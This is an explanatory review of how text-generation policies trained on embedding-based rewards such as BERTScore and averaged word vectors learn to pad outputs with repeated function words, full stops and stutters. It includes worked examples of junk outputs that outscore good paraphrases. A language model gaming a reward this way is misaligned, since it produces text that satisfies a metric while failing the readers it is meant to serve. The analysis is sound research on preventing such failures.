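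Models differ a great deal in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, then set selected vectors to zero at one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the vectors for full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient. Accuracy collapsed when the team zeroed them and stayed high when they zeroed nearly all the others. This was true of one of the 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none of the layers in Google's Gemma.

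These results make the repetition harder to explain. If a comma's vector encodes the text before it, the vector of a misplaced comma should be a poor match for those of commas in good text, and an embedding reward should be able to detect it. The evidence for BERT itself is weaker, because its attention runs in both directions, which makes it less necessary to collect earlier text in a punctuation mark.

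### How frequent tokens affect their neighbours

A repeated token also affects the reward through the vectors of the words around it. BERT mixes information between tokens by attention. In each attention head (one of twelve parallel units in a layer), the output for token $i$ is a weighted sum over all tokens in the text:

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(\mathbf{x}_j)$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how heavily token $j$ is weighted when the model updates token $i$'s vector, and $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ is a transformed version of token $j$'s vector. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that many heads concentrate their weight on full stops, commas and the special markers that BERT adds to its input. This could suggest that these delimiters strongly influence the rest of the sentence.

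Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a large attention weight has little effect if the vector it multiplies is short. They measured the length of the whole product $\alpha_{ij} f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The short vectors of full stops, commas and special markers largely cancelled their large weights, so these tokens generally contributed little. Frequent words in general also tended to have shorter transformed vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most frequent) and the length of its transformed vector $f(\mathbf{x}_j)$ was 0.75, and still 0.69 without punctuation and special markers.

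Context therefore seems to strongly affect the embeddings of frequent tokens, while these tokens have little effect on the embeddings of others. Adding them as filler would then do little to lower any reward that averages over tokens. If an extra comma hardly changes the vectors of its neighbours, they score about the same as before, and the comma adds its own score. An extra noun would be more likely to change those vectors.

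The word-replacement test in the 2020 paper is a reason for some caution, though. Schmidt and Hofmann drew the new words in proportion to their frequency, so many were function words or punctuation marks, and a replacement still affected about seven embeddings on average. That average covers all replacements, and the loss of the old word may have caused much of the change. Neither study measured how inserting extra function words affects the embeddings of neighbouring tokens.

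BERT also appears to mark frequent tokens in a few dimensions. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, examined two dimensions with unusually large parameters. Disabling both reduced accuracy on MNLI, a test of logical inference between sentences, from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect. The size of a token's values in these two dimensions correlates with the token's frequency, and without them BERT no longer concentrates its attention on special markers and punctuation. The correlation is strongest in the first layers for one dimension and in the middle layers for the other, and it is weak for both near the output. A reward that uses BERT's last layer would therefore contain less of this frequency signal than one that uses a middle layer.

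### Why hard-to-match tokens could still earn a high reward

Low self-similarity means that two random occurrences of "the" have rather different vectors. However, the BERT-gram reward compares a generated token with the nearest of up to 100 centres, so a token whose uses form many distinct, tight clusters could have low self-similarity and still earn a high reward.

Suppose a token has $m$ equally common uses. Two occurrences of the same use have a cosine similarity of $a$, and two occurrences of different uses a similarity of $b$. With many occurrences, the self-similarity before the baseline correction is about

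$$\frac{a}{m} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{m}\Big)\, b$$

With 100 uses, the first term almost vanishes, and self-similarity mostly reflects how far apart the uses are. The reward depends on $a$ instead. If all vectors have length $L$, the mean of many vectors of the same use has a squared length of about $L^2 a$, and the dot product of another such vector with it is also about $L^2 a$. The squared distance between them is therefore

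$$L^2 - 2L^2 a + L^2 a = L^2(1 - a)$$

The table compares such a token with a content word whose vectors form a single loose cloud. It uses a length of 10 and the $\gamma$ of 0.06 from the 2020 experiment.

| Invented example | Full stop with 100 tight uses | Noun with one loose use |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a use | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Similarity between uses | 0.20 | none |
| Self-similarity | 0.21 | 0.50 |
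| Squared distance to nearest centre | 5 | 50 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.05 |

The full stop has less than half the noun's self-similarity but receives about 15 times the credit. Subtracting the anisotropy baseline wouldn't change this, because it lowers both self-similarities by the same amount.

Using 100 centres for the noun as well would make little difference. If vectors are spread evenly over 768 dimensions, even the best choice of 100 centres reduces the average squared distance by only about 1%. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so the reduction would be larger, though probably still much smaller than for a token with separate, tight clusters.

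Ethayarajh's self-similarity measure averages over the ways people use "the", but a policy can keep to whichever use gets the highest reward. Even for a token with 100 uses, one very tight cluster of embeddings that is easy to reach would be enough for repetition to increase the reward.

None of these studies measured whether function words and punctuation form such tight clusters. The best indirect support is the structural neighbours that Rajaee and Pilehvar found, which show that occurrences of the full stop are grouped by something other than meaning. Ethayarajh found that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. This is evidence against a handful of tight clusters, but the percentage would also be low for a word with dozens of equally common, unrelated uses.

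Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring the spread directly. For each of 39,621 words, they embedded ten occurrences from Wikipedia with BERT and computed the radius of the smallest sphere that contains all ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so the vectors of more frequent words tend to take up more space. But ten occurrences are too few to detect tight clusters. If a word had 100 equally common uses, on average fewer than one of the 45 pairs of vectors would come from the same use.

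Their figures do allow a rough check of another possible cause, the averaged BERT-grams of frequent tokens. Averaging can halve the expected squared distance compared with that of an equally spread-out rare word. Zhou and colleagues found, in a regression on 1,253 words, that the radius of a word's cluster of embeddings grows by 0.39 with each doubling of the word's frequency. By that estimate, a word that occurs 30 million times in BERT's training text has a radius of about 15.3, compared with 11.4 for one that occurs 30,000 times. Its squared radius is 1.8 times as large, so the greater spread of frequent words would almost cancel the advantage of their averaged centres. Tight clusters would still be needed to give frequent tokens a clear advantage, unless punctuation departs from this trend.

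The explanation also depends on the 100 centres coming from a large corpus. BERTScore compares an output with one reference or a few, which might contain one full stop and two instances of "the". A generated full stop gets a high similarity only if its context resembles that of a token in the reference. Low self-similarity should therefore discourage repetition under BERTScore. If a policy trained on BERTScore still repeats function words, the cause must be something else.

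### Cosine similarity and distance

Ethayarajh measured cosine similarity, while the BERT-gram reward uses squared distance. The two are related by

$$\|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{v}\|^2 - 2\,\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v})$$

Short vectors can be close together even if they point in different directions. For example, two vectors of length 5 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a squared distance of 25, while two vectors of length 10 with a similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 40. If function words had short vectors, they could have low self-similarity and still lie close to their BERT-grams.

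Frequent words have shorter vectors than rare words at BERT's input. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured the fixed vectors BERT starts with before it takes context into account. The average length is 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.45 for words beyond rank 5,000. The frequent words also lie closer to their nearest neighbours. The contextual embeddings, which the reward uses, show the opposite pattern.

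| Vectors in BERT | Length for frequent words | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input vectors | Shorter | Li and colleagues |
| Transformed vectors inside attention | Shorter | Kobayashi and colleagues |
| Contextual embeddings | Longer | Zhou and colleagues |

In a sample of 10,000 words, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between a word's frequency and the average length of its contextual embeddings. The average distance between two occurrences of a word also rose with its frequency (correlation 0.60). Random occurrences of a frequent word are therefore far apart by either measure, so using distance instead of cosine similarity does not resolve the puzzle. Schmidt and Hofmann used DistilBERT, whose vectors might differ. Punctuation could also be an exception, since Zhou and colleagues studied words.

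The thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a similar change between layers. In the lower layers of three models related to BERT, frequent tokens lie near the centre of the whole distribution of embeddings and rare ones at the edge. The effect fades towards the upper layers. A vector near the centre is on average closer to all the others, so a reward that allows a match with any token, as BERTScore does, might favour frequent tokens more if it uses a lower layer than if it uses an upper one.

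Anisotropy also affects BERTScore and the BERT-gram reward differently. If all embeddings share a large component, it raises every cosine similarity, so BERTScore gives unrelated tokens some credit for it. The BERT-gram reward subtracts one vector from another, which cancels the shared component.

Cosine similarity can also be a poor guide to what two vectors contain. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) showed this for whole sentences. In Electra, the average of a sentence's token vectors has a cosine similarity near zero with the vector of the special token that represents the whole sentence, but the two performed about equally well on tests of morphology, syntax and meaning.

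### The context created by repetition

All of these measurements come from text that people wrote. A policy that repeats a token creates contexts that are rare in such text, and this could raise or lower the reward.

The reward for a run of full stops would fall as the run got longer if the unusual context moved their vectors away from all the BERT-grams, including any from the ellipses in BooksCorpus. A large shift is less certain for two reasons. First, the full stops may have little effect on each other, if the small contributions that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in ordinary text stay small in a run. Second, tokens in the same sentence tend to have similar vectors. Ethayarajh found that in all but one layer of BERT, the similarity between words and the average vector of their sentence exceeded his baseline by more than 0.20. In tests by Nastase and Merlo, the tokens of a sentence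 were even closer together in three related models, RoBERTa, Electra and DeBERTa.

The tokens in a run of ten full stops are identical and share a sentence, so they differ mainly in position. Their vectors are probably similar, so either most would lie near the same BERT-gram or most would lie far from any. The run could therefore earn high credit for nearly all of its tokens or for almost none. If a policy found a context in which repeated full stops lie near a centre, each additional one would earn about the same high credit, at least until the added tokens changed the context enough to move the vectors away. This is a guess, because none of these studies embedded such runs.

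Schmidt and Hofmann published their code, so settling the question should take fairly little work. One could embed BooksCorpus sentences that were not used in the clustering and measure the squared distance from each token to its nearest BERT-gram, separately for function words, punctuation and content words. Repeating this with extra commas in the sentences, and then with runs of full stops, would also show how repetition affects the reward. If function words and punctuation lay farther from their nearest BERT-grams than nouns do, the embeddings would be an unlikely cause. The fixed output lengths, which may have encouraged filler, and the policy's tendency to sample frequent tokens would then be the more plausible explanations.

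## Summarisers trained on BERTScore

A repeated function word has far fewer vectors to match in BERTScore than in Schmidt and Hofmann's BERT-grams. A year before Schmidt and Hofmann's experiment, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) trained summarisers on BERTScore in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*. With BERTScore as the only reward, the summaries had less repetition than those from the ROUGE-based training they compared it with.

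The team used two datasets of English news. Gigaword has 3.8 million short texts, each with a one-sentence summary much like a headline. CNN/Daily Mail has 287,000 longer articles with summaries of several sentences, which the team limited to 100 tokens. The policy was a small network that could also copy words from the article. The team first trained it with cross-entropy on the human summaries, then started reinforcement learning from the best version.

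The reward was BERTScore's $F_1$. Li and colleagues left out idf weighting because the standard procedure computes the weights from the test set, and because ROUGE has no such weighting. Function words and full stops therefore counted as much as nouns and verbs. The researchers trained one policy on BERTScore alone, one on an equal mixture of BERTScore and ROUGE, and one on BERTScore with some cross-entropy training mixed in. Their main baseline used ROUGE and cross-entropy.

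### Self-critical training

All of these policies learned by self-critical training, a version of REINFORCE that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. For each article $x$ the policy writes two summaries. It samples one, $y^s$, token by token, and produces the other, $\hat{y}$, greedily, by always choosing the most probable next token. The reward of the greedy summary is the baseline:

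$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\big(r(y^s) - r(\hat{y})\big)\sum_{t} \log p\big(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \dots, y^s_{t-1}, x\big)$$

Minimising this loss makes the sample more probable if it scores higher than the greedy summary and less probable if it scores lower. The greedy summary is what the policy would write if used now, so training favours samples that improve on its current behaviour. The method also needs no second network to estimate the baseline. Rennie and colleagues used it to raise the best score on a captioning benchmark from 104.9 to 114.7. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) later presented a baseline that works better without extra computation.

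The greedy baseline weakens the training signal about repetition that the policy has already learned. If a policy has learned to end its summaries with a stray full stop, the sampled and greedy summaries both contain it, and its effects on their rewards largely cancel. The policy gets a clear signal about the full stop only when it samples a summary without it.

### Why summarisers mix in cross-entropy

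Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) brought self-critical training to summarisation in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Because a policy can raise this score without writing readable text, they added the cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{XE}}$ on the human summary:

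$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1 - \gamma)\, L_{\text{XE}}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984. This gives cross-entropy a weight of only 0.0016, but the reinforcement loss is much smaller before weighting because it is multiplied by the difference between two rewards. If the sampled summary's reward is 0.016 higher than the greedy summary's, the reinforcement term is only about ten times as strong as the cross-entropy term.

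The addition made a large difference to readers. On 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | Readability | Relevance | ROUGE-1 on the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 6.76 | 7.14 | 38.30 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 4.18 | 6.32 | 41.16 |
| Both | 7.04 | 7.45 | 39.87 |

The policy trained on the reward alone got the highest ROUGE score and the worst ratings. The most common fault in its summaries was a series of short, truncated sentences at the end. In the printed example, a summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scores 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the readable summary from the mixed policy scores 44.00.

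These stray function words and full stops look much like the failure in the 2020 experiment, but the reward that produced them only counts words. So this kind of text can arise without any peculiarity in how BERT embeds frequent tokens. The example may understate the problem, because at test time Paulus and colleagues blocked their summarisers from writing the same three-token sequence twice, which rules out even a run of four full stops.

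### Repetition with BERTScore

Li and colleagues wanted to see what the policy had learned from each objective, so they did not block repeats. They measured the percentage of word sequences in the outputs that were repeated and the percentage that did not occur in the article.

| Training | Gigaword: repeated words | Gigaword: new words | CNN/Daily Mail: repeated five-word sequences | CNN/Daily Mail: new five-word sequences |
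|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE and cross-entropy | 11.57% | 16.33% | 66.82% | 21.32% |
| BERTScore and ROUGE | 18.42% | 15.97% | 50.41% | 34.70% |
| BERTScore and cross-entropy | 20.15% | 16.24% | 25.98% | 31.80% |
| BERTScore alone | 7.20% | 19.17% | 22.03% | 41.35% |

Training on BERTScore alone gave the lowest repetition on both datasets. On CNN/Daily Mail, its rate was a third of the baseline's, and both mixtures also repeated less than the baseline. On Gigaword, both mixtures repeated more than the baseline. Adding a little cross-entropy training nearly tripled the repetition of BERTScore alone, which is odd, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. Longer summaries would repeat more words, but the paper doesn't give output lengths.

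The repetition rates for the two datasets also use different units. On Gigaword, any second occurrence of a word counts, including normal ones. One of the human summaries, "european finance ministers urge swedes to vote yes to euro", repeats "to", which is one word in ten. A rate of 7.20% could therefore be close to normal. On CNN/Daily Mail, only repeated five-word sequences count, which detects looping phrases and long runs of full stops but not "the the". Paulus and colleagues observed that human summaries in this dataset almost never repeat even a three-word sequence, so 22.03% is a lot of repetition.

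Neither measure separates function words and punctuation from content words. The table also omits results for the policy before reinforcement learning, so training with BERTScore may have reduced repetition or only increased it less than training with ROUGE did.

The average scores are more informative about this specific failure, because a policy that padded its summaries with easily matched tokens should gain precision but little or no recall. On Gigaword, training on BERTScore alone lowered precision from 67.61 to 67.34 and raised recall from 64.53 to 67.28, so the whole gain came from covering more of the reference. On CNN/Daily Mail, both rose by about four points. (The paper prints the recall formula for precision as well, presumably by mistake, since the scores differ.) ROUGE-L also rose, from 40.77 to 41.73 on Gigaword and from 29.46 to 30.96 on CNN/Daily Mail, although this policy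 was not trained on it.

### Human judgments

The team then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare summaries of 500 randomly chosen articles with the summaries from the ROUGE and cross-entropy baseline. The workers saw each article but not the human summary.

| Compared with the baseline | Gigaword: better / worse / tie | CNN/Daily Mail: better / worse / tie |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore alone, relevance | 45.4 / 27.2 / 27.4% | 48.7 / 38.5 / 12.8% |
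| BERTScore alone, fluency | 45.4 / 28.8 / 25.8% | 54.0 / 31.7 / 14.3% |
| BERTScore and cross-entropy, relevance | 31.0 / 25.2 / 43.8% | 51.1 / 34.1 / 14.8% |
| BERTScore and cross-entropy, fluency | 40.2 / 19.6 / 40.2% | 55.8 / 28.5 / 15.6% |

Both policies won every comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that BERTScore, unlike ROUGE, can produce readable text without cross-entropy. The judgments support this, at least relative to the baseline, and make it unlikely that either policy had collapsed into function words.

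They also cast doubt on the repetition rates for Gigaword. Leaving out ties, the policy trained on BERTScore alone won 61% of the fluency comparisons and had a repetition rate of 7.20%. The policy trained on BERTScore and cross-entropy won 67%, but its repetition rate was 20.15%. Most of the repeated words were probably harmless.

### The "euro euro" summary

One printed output does contain a stutter. The source article reports that European finance ministers urged Swedes to vote to adopt the euro. The human summary is quoted above, and all three systems replaced "european" with "eu".

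| End of the summary | Trained on | BERTScore $F_1$ | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vote yes to euro" | ROUGE and cross-entropy | 96.63 | 93.47 |
| "vote yes to euro euro" | BERTScore alone | 95.05 | 93.47 |
| "vote yes to adopting euro" | BERTScore and cross-entropy | 90.38 | 88.89 |

Li and colleagues cite this example as evidence that repetition lowers BERTScore. The repetition lowers it by 1.58 points, but the accurate extra word "adopting" lowers it by 6.25 points. Self-critical training with a clean greedy summary as the baseline would therefore penalise a sample with "adopting" about four times as heavily as one with the repetition.

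If the clean summary has ten tokens, its precision and recall are both 0.966, and the extra word leaves the other similarities unchanged, then an $F_1$ of 0.9505 requires a precision of 0.935. The second "euro" would therefore have a similarity of about 0.62 with its best match. Even though it exactly copies a word in the reference, it scored well below 1, presumably because its context was wrong.

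The same calculation gives "adopting" a similarity of −0.33, which is implausible because even unrelated words tend to have positive similarities in BERT. With a similarity of zero, the score would have dropped only to 92.0. So "adopting" must also have shifted the vectors of the words around it and worsened their matches.

How much a repeated token lowers the score depends on the average similarity of the other tokens in the summary. A repeat with a similarity of 0.62 hurts a summary that averages 0.97. But this policy's precision on Gigaword averages 0.67, so the same repeat would lower the $F_1$ of a typical ten-token summary by only about 0.2 points. A repeat with a similarity of 0.7 would raise it slightly.

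The equal ROUGE-L scores are strange, because the stutter makes the summary longer without extending the series of words it shares with the reference. Standard ROUGE-L should penalise it as much as "adopting". An implementation that counts each distinct word once might explain the scores. If the baseline's reward had the same flaw, ROUGE would not have discouraged repeats at all. That could partly account for the baseline's rate of 66.82% on CNN/Daily Mail, and would make the comparison too favourable to BERTScore.

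### Why a collapse is less likely under $F_1$

The BERT-gram reward had no recall term, and an example with invented similarities shows how much that matters. The reference is "the cat sat down ." and a policy writes "the the . . ." instead. Each "the" matches the reference at 0.9 and each full stop at 0.95. The words "cat", "sat" and "down" find nothing better than 0.4 in the output. Then

$$P = \frac{2 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.95}{5} = 0.93 \qquad R = \frac{0.9 + 3 \times 0.4 + 0.95}{5} = 0.61$$

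and $F_1$ is 0.74. A paraphrase in which every token matches at 0.8 scores 0.80 on all three measures.

| Output | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the the . . ." | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Precision prefers the junk by a wide margin, while $F_1$ prefers the paraphrase.

A policy would normally reach the junk output through small changes, and $F_1$ penalises those too. Suppose the policy replaces one content word of the paraphrase with a full stop that matches at 0.95. Precision rises to 0.83, but the best match for the corresponding reference word falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Recall drops to 0.75, even though the reference's full stop now has a better match, and $F_1$ falls to 0.79. A second replacement lowers $F_1$ to 0.75.

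Appending five full stops to the paraphrase, however, raises precision to 0.88, recall to 0.83 and $F_1$ from 0.80 to 0.85. If anything prevents such padding, it is a low similarity for misplaced tokens, like the 0.62 for the second "euro". But "euro" is a content word, and Li and colleagues published no similarities for repeated full stops or function words.

The two experiments differ in many other ways. The summariser has only one reference per article. It writes about a given text, which rules out most sentences, and it can copy whole phrases from that text. Its cross-entropy training continued until the best version, while the 2020 policy still produced a lot of nonsense after cross-entropy training. The summariser can also end its output at any point, so it has no assigned length. No experiment changes these factors one at a time, so recall is only a plausible reason for the different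 outcomes.

### Later summarisers

BERTScore did not become a standard reward for summarisation. In *RewardsOfSum*, Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2021) used ROUGE-L because researchers usually judge summaries by ROUGE, and they cited Li and colleagues' finding that a BERTScore reward does not necessarily raise ROUGE scores. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019) reports that BERTScore worked poorly as a reward for radiology reports because its underlying model was trained mostly on web and news text. More recent projects often use other rewards. For example, *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) combines a reward for covering the right topics with one for length. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) trains a summariser on several rewards at once and evaluates it mainly with UniEval, which scores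 coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

Wan and Bansal (2022) used the version of BERTScore that should be easiest to exploit. In *Evaluating and Improving Factuality in Multimodal Abstractive Summarization*, they wanted summaries of illustrated articles to contain only facts from the source, so their reward used only BERTScore's precision and compared the summary with the whole article instead of a reference. An article contains many full stops and instances of "the", so a misplaced one in the summary has a good chance of closely matching one in the article. The reward weighted this precision at 0.75 and the similarity between the summary and the images at 0.25.

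Wan and Bansal's summaries evidently didn't collapse into strings of function words. That would have sharply lowered ROUGE-2, which measures word pairs shared with the reference, but on a dataset of single-sentence summaries it rose slightly from 32.18 to 32.60. Human judges found 95.0% of the summaries faithful to the text, up from 88.7%. However, Wan and Bansal used several safeguards. They alternated the reward with ROUGE-2 from one training step to the next, mixed in cross-entropy with $\gamma = 0.998$, and started from BART, a much stronger pretrained model than the one Li and colleagues had. The ROUGE-2 steps serve the same purpose as BLEU in the 2020 mixture. Wan and Bansal give no repetition rate, so occasional repetition could have gone unnoticed.

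Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, measured stutters by counting the outputs in which a word or word sequence occurs twice in a row, as in "euro euro". Their method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. After cross-entropy training, the summariser writes several candidate summaries for each training article, and this set stays fixed. Further training then raises the probability of the candidates that are closer to the reference, relative to the others. They measure closeness with an $F_1$ like BERTScore's, but they compute it from the summariser's own contextual vectors and add up the scores for spans of one, two, four and eight tokens.

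| Outputs with an immediate repeat | Before | After | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.13% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| XSum (news) | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Reddit posts | 0.90% | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| SAMSum (chats) | 0.20% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

Repeats were already rare before the additional training and became almost as rare as in human summaries. These figures are for decoding with length normalisation, a common correction that stops a model from preferring short outputs. Unlike the table from Li and colleagues, this one includes that earlier model, so the reduction is clear.

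It is less clear that the embeddings are responsible. Longer spans make junk harder to match, because a run of eight full stops has no close counterpart in a normal summary. The fixed candidates are probably an even stronger safeguard. The model never receives a score for anything it writes during this training, so a high score can't reinforce a string of full stops. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the candidates by ROUGE instead, the summaries improved by almost the same amount (3.26% on their combined ROUGE score, compared with 3.20% for the contextual vectors). They don't report how often that version repeated itself.

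## Translation systems trained on embedding similarity

The embedding rewards described so far compare individual tokens. Wieting and colleagues instead trained their translation systems with a reward that compares whole sentences, using vectors that ignore context. Each token has a fixed vector of 300 numbers, and a sentence's vector is the average of its token vectors. The reward is based on the cosine similarity between the sentence vectors of the output and the reference. The embedding model learned its vectors from 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases, by training to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to other sentences.

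In early experiments, nothing stopped a translation system trained on embedding similarity from learning to write long sentences, often with repeated words. These embeddings ignored context, so an embedding reward can permit repetition even when it doesn't use contextual embeddings.

### Why an average permits repetition

If a translation has $m$ tokens with vectors $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_m$, writing it out twice gives the average

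$$\frac{1}{2m}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{y}_j + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{y}_j\Big) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{y}_j$$

which is the average for a single copy. A perfect translation therefore has a similarity of 1 whether it appears once, twice or ten times.

This means that repetition doesn't lower the reward, and it can raise the reward when a translation is imperfect. Suppose the translation's token vectors add up to (3, 4) and those of the reference to (4, 3), a similarity of 0.96. Repeating a word with the vector (1, 0) changes the translation's sum to (4, 4) and raises the similarity to 0.99. A second repeat raises it to almost 1, and a third lowers it slightly. Repeating a word can thus make up for a related word that the translation lacks.

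Repeating function words is a poor way to hack a reward that compares averaged word vectors. Wieting and colleagues cite earlier findings that, in models that average word vectors, the words with the most information about meaning have the longest vectors. Suppose the words of a translation add up to a vector of length 10 that points the same way as the reference. Adding five copies of a function word, each with a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to that sum, lowers the similarity only to 0.97. Adding one wrong noun with a vector of length 3 at right angles lowers it to 0.96. Extra function words therefore reduce the reward only slightly, but they are unlikely to raise it, and a text of nothing but "the" would presumably score badly. Under the BERT-gram reward, by contrast, a string of full stops can score well.

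### What the length penalty prevents

Wieting and colleagues first tried penalising only outputs longer than the reference, but this favoured short sentences. They settled on a penalty for any difference in length:

$$\text{reward} = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{y}}, \bar{\mathbf{z}}) \cdot \Big(e^{\,1 - \text{longer}/\text{shorter}}\Big)^{0.25}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}$ are the average vectors of the output and the reference, and "longer" and "shorter" are the lengths of the longer and shorter text. For a 20-token output and a 10-token reference, the bracket is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and its fourth root is 0.78. A perfect translation written out twice therefore scores 0.78 instead of 1. The exponent of 0.25 weakens the penalty, which slightly improved performance in initial experiments.

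The penalty for a single extra token is much smaller. It multiplies the score by 0.975 if the output would otherwise match a 10-token reference in length. If the translation in the earlier example had ten tokens, the first repeat would still raise the reward from 0.96 to 0.966, but the second would lower it to 0.951. Replacing another word with a repeated one doesn't change the length, so the penalty can't discourage it.

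### Gains in three languages and repetition in Turkish

The team trained systems to translate four languages into English, starting with cross-entropy. They then used minimum risk training, which works with a short list of likely translations instead of a single random sample. The system lists its eight most probable translations of a sentence, and training minimises their expected cost:

$$L_{\text{risk}} = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \big(1 - r(y)\big)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} p(y' \mid x)}$$

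$\mathcal{Y}$ is the list, $x$ is the source sentence and $r(y)$ is the reward. The mixture still included some cross-entropy training, with a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, because the similarity measure doesn't capture fluency. Human raters then scored 200 translations per language from 0 to 5 for how well they conveyed the content of the reference.

| Source language | BLEU: cross-entropy / BLEU reward / embedding reward | Human rating: same order |
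|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 / 27.92 / 28.56 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 / 17.38 / 17.60 | 0.98 / 0.90 / 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 / 17.97 / 18.44 | 1.22 / 1.21 / 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 / 15.10 / 15.47 | 0.98 / 1.03 / 0.78 |

The embedding reward produced higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU. Compared with BLEU training, it also improved accuracy more for nouns and numbers than for determiners such as "the", as expected if content words have longer vectors. All the ratings are low, though. A rating of 1 means the translation has the right topic but the wrong meaning.

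For Turkish, the system trained on embeddings had the best automatic scores but the worst human rating. Wieting and colleagues found that repetition was a significant problem in its output but not in the output of the other two Turkish systems. They don't give a repetition rate or say which words the system repeated.

One of their printed failures shows how little the length penalty can do. The reference is "We are talking about the 21st century: servants." and the output is "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants." Counting punctuation, the output has 11 tokens and the reference has 10, so the penalty takes off about 2.5%. The cross-entropy system wrote exactly the same sentence, so here the embedding reward only failed to remove a repetition that already existed. (The raters gave the two identical sentences scores of 1 and 0, which suggests some noise in the ratings.)

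Wieting and colleagues suspect that their reward needs a minimum translation quality to start from, because the Turkish system had the lowest BLEU score. The human ratings support this less. Before the reward was introduced, Turkish was rated the same as Czech and slightly higher than German, although ratings of different sentences are hard to compare.

In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained the translation model NLLB-200 on 13 target languages. Half of the reward was the cosine similarity between a translation and its source, computed with LaBSE, a model that embeds sentences from many languages in one space. The other half came from COMET-Kiwi, a metric trained on human ratings. They conclude that gains tend to be largest where the model starts out weakest. But in the results for their larger model, gains correlate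 positively with starting quality (0.67) when the outlier Traditional Chinese is excluded, which fits the suspicion of Wieting and colleagues better.

Tibetan was one of the weak languages. Its score on chrF++, which counts shared character and word sequences, rose by 3 points from 23.4 in a run of about 3,000 steps. In a run of 10,000 steps it fell below 2.0 unless the team stopped training early. They blame the way the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. It samples several translations of a sentence and computes for each

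$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + 0.0001}$$

which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages translation $i$. With two translations that score 0.60 and 0.80, $A$ is about −1 and 1. With scores of 0.800 and 0.801, it is still −0.83 and 0.83, although the difference is 200 times smaller. Once all samples score about the same, even a meaningless difference in reward can therefore have a large effect on the policy. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues describe the resulting output as degenerate without saying whether it was repetitive.

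### BERTScore as a loss function

In *BERTTune*, Jauregi Unanue, Parnell and Piccardi (2021) trained translation systems on BERTScore's $F_1$ without reinforcement learning. BERTScore is differentiable, so in principle one can compute how a small change in the translation system would change the score. But choosing a particular word prevents this, because slightly raising a word's probability usually leaves the choice unchanged.

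They therefore replaced the chosen word with a soft prediction. If the system gives word $i$ the probability $p_{j,i}$ at position $j$, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is that word's input vector in BERT, then BERT receives

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}}_j = \sum_i p_{j,i}\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

If the model gives "film" a probability of 0.6 and "movie" 0.4, the blended vector lies 60% of the way from "movie" to "film". BERT turns these blended vectors into contextual embeddings, and training follows the derivative of $-F_1$ back to the probabilities without changing BERT. The version that generally worked best, Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise to the probabilities and sharpens them until nearly all the weight is on one word.

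For German to English, this version raised BLEU from 33.61 to 33.97 and BERTScore from 77.56 to 78.32. On the other three language pairs, BERTScore rose by 0.02 to 0.41 points.

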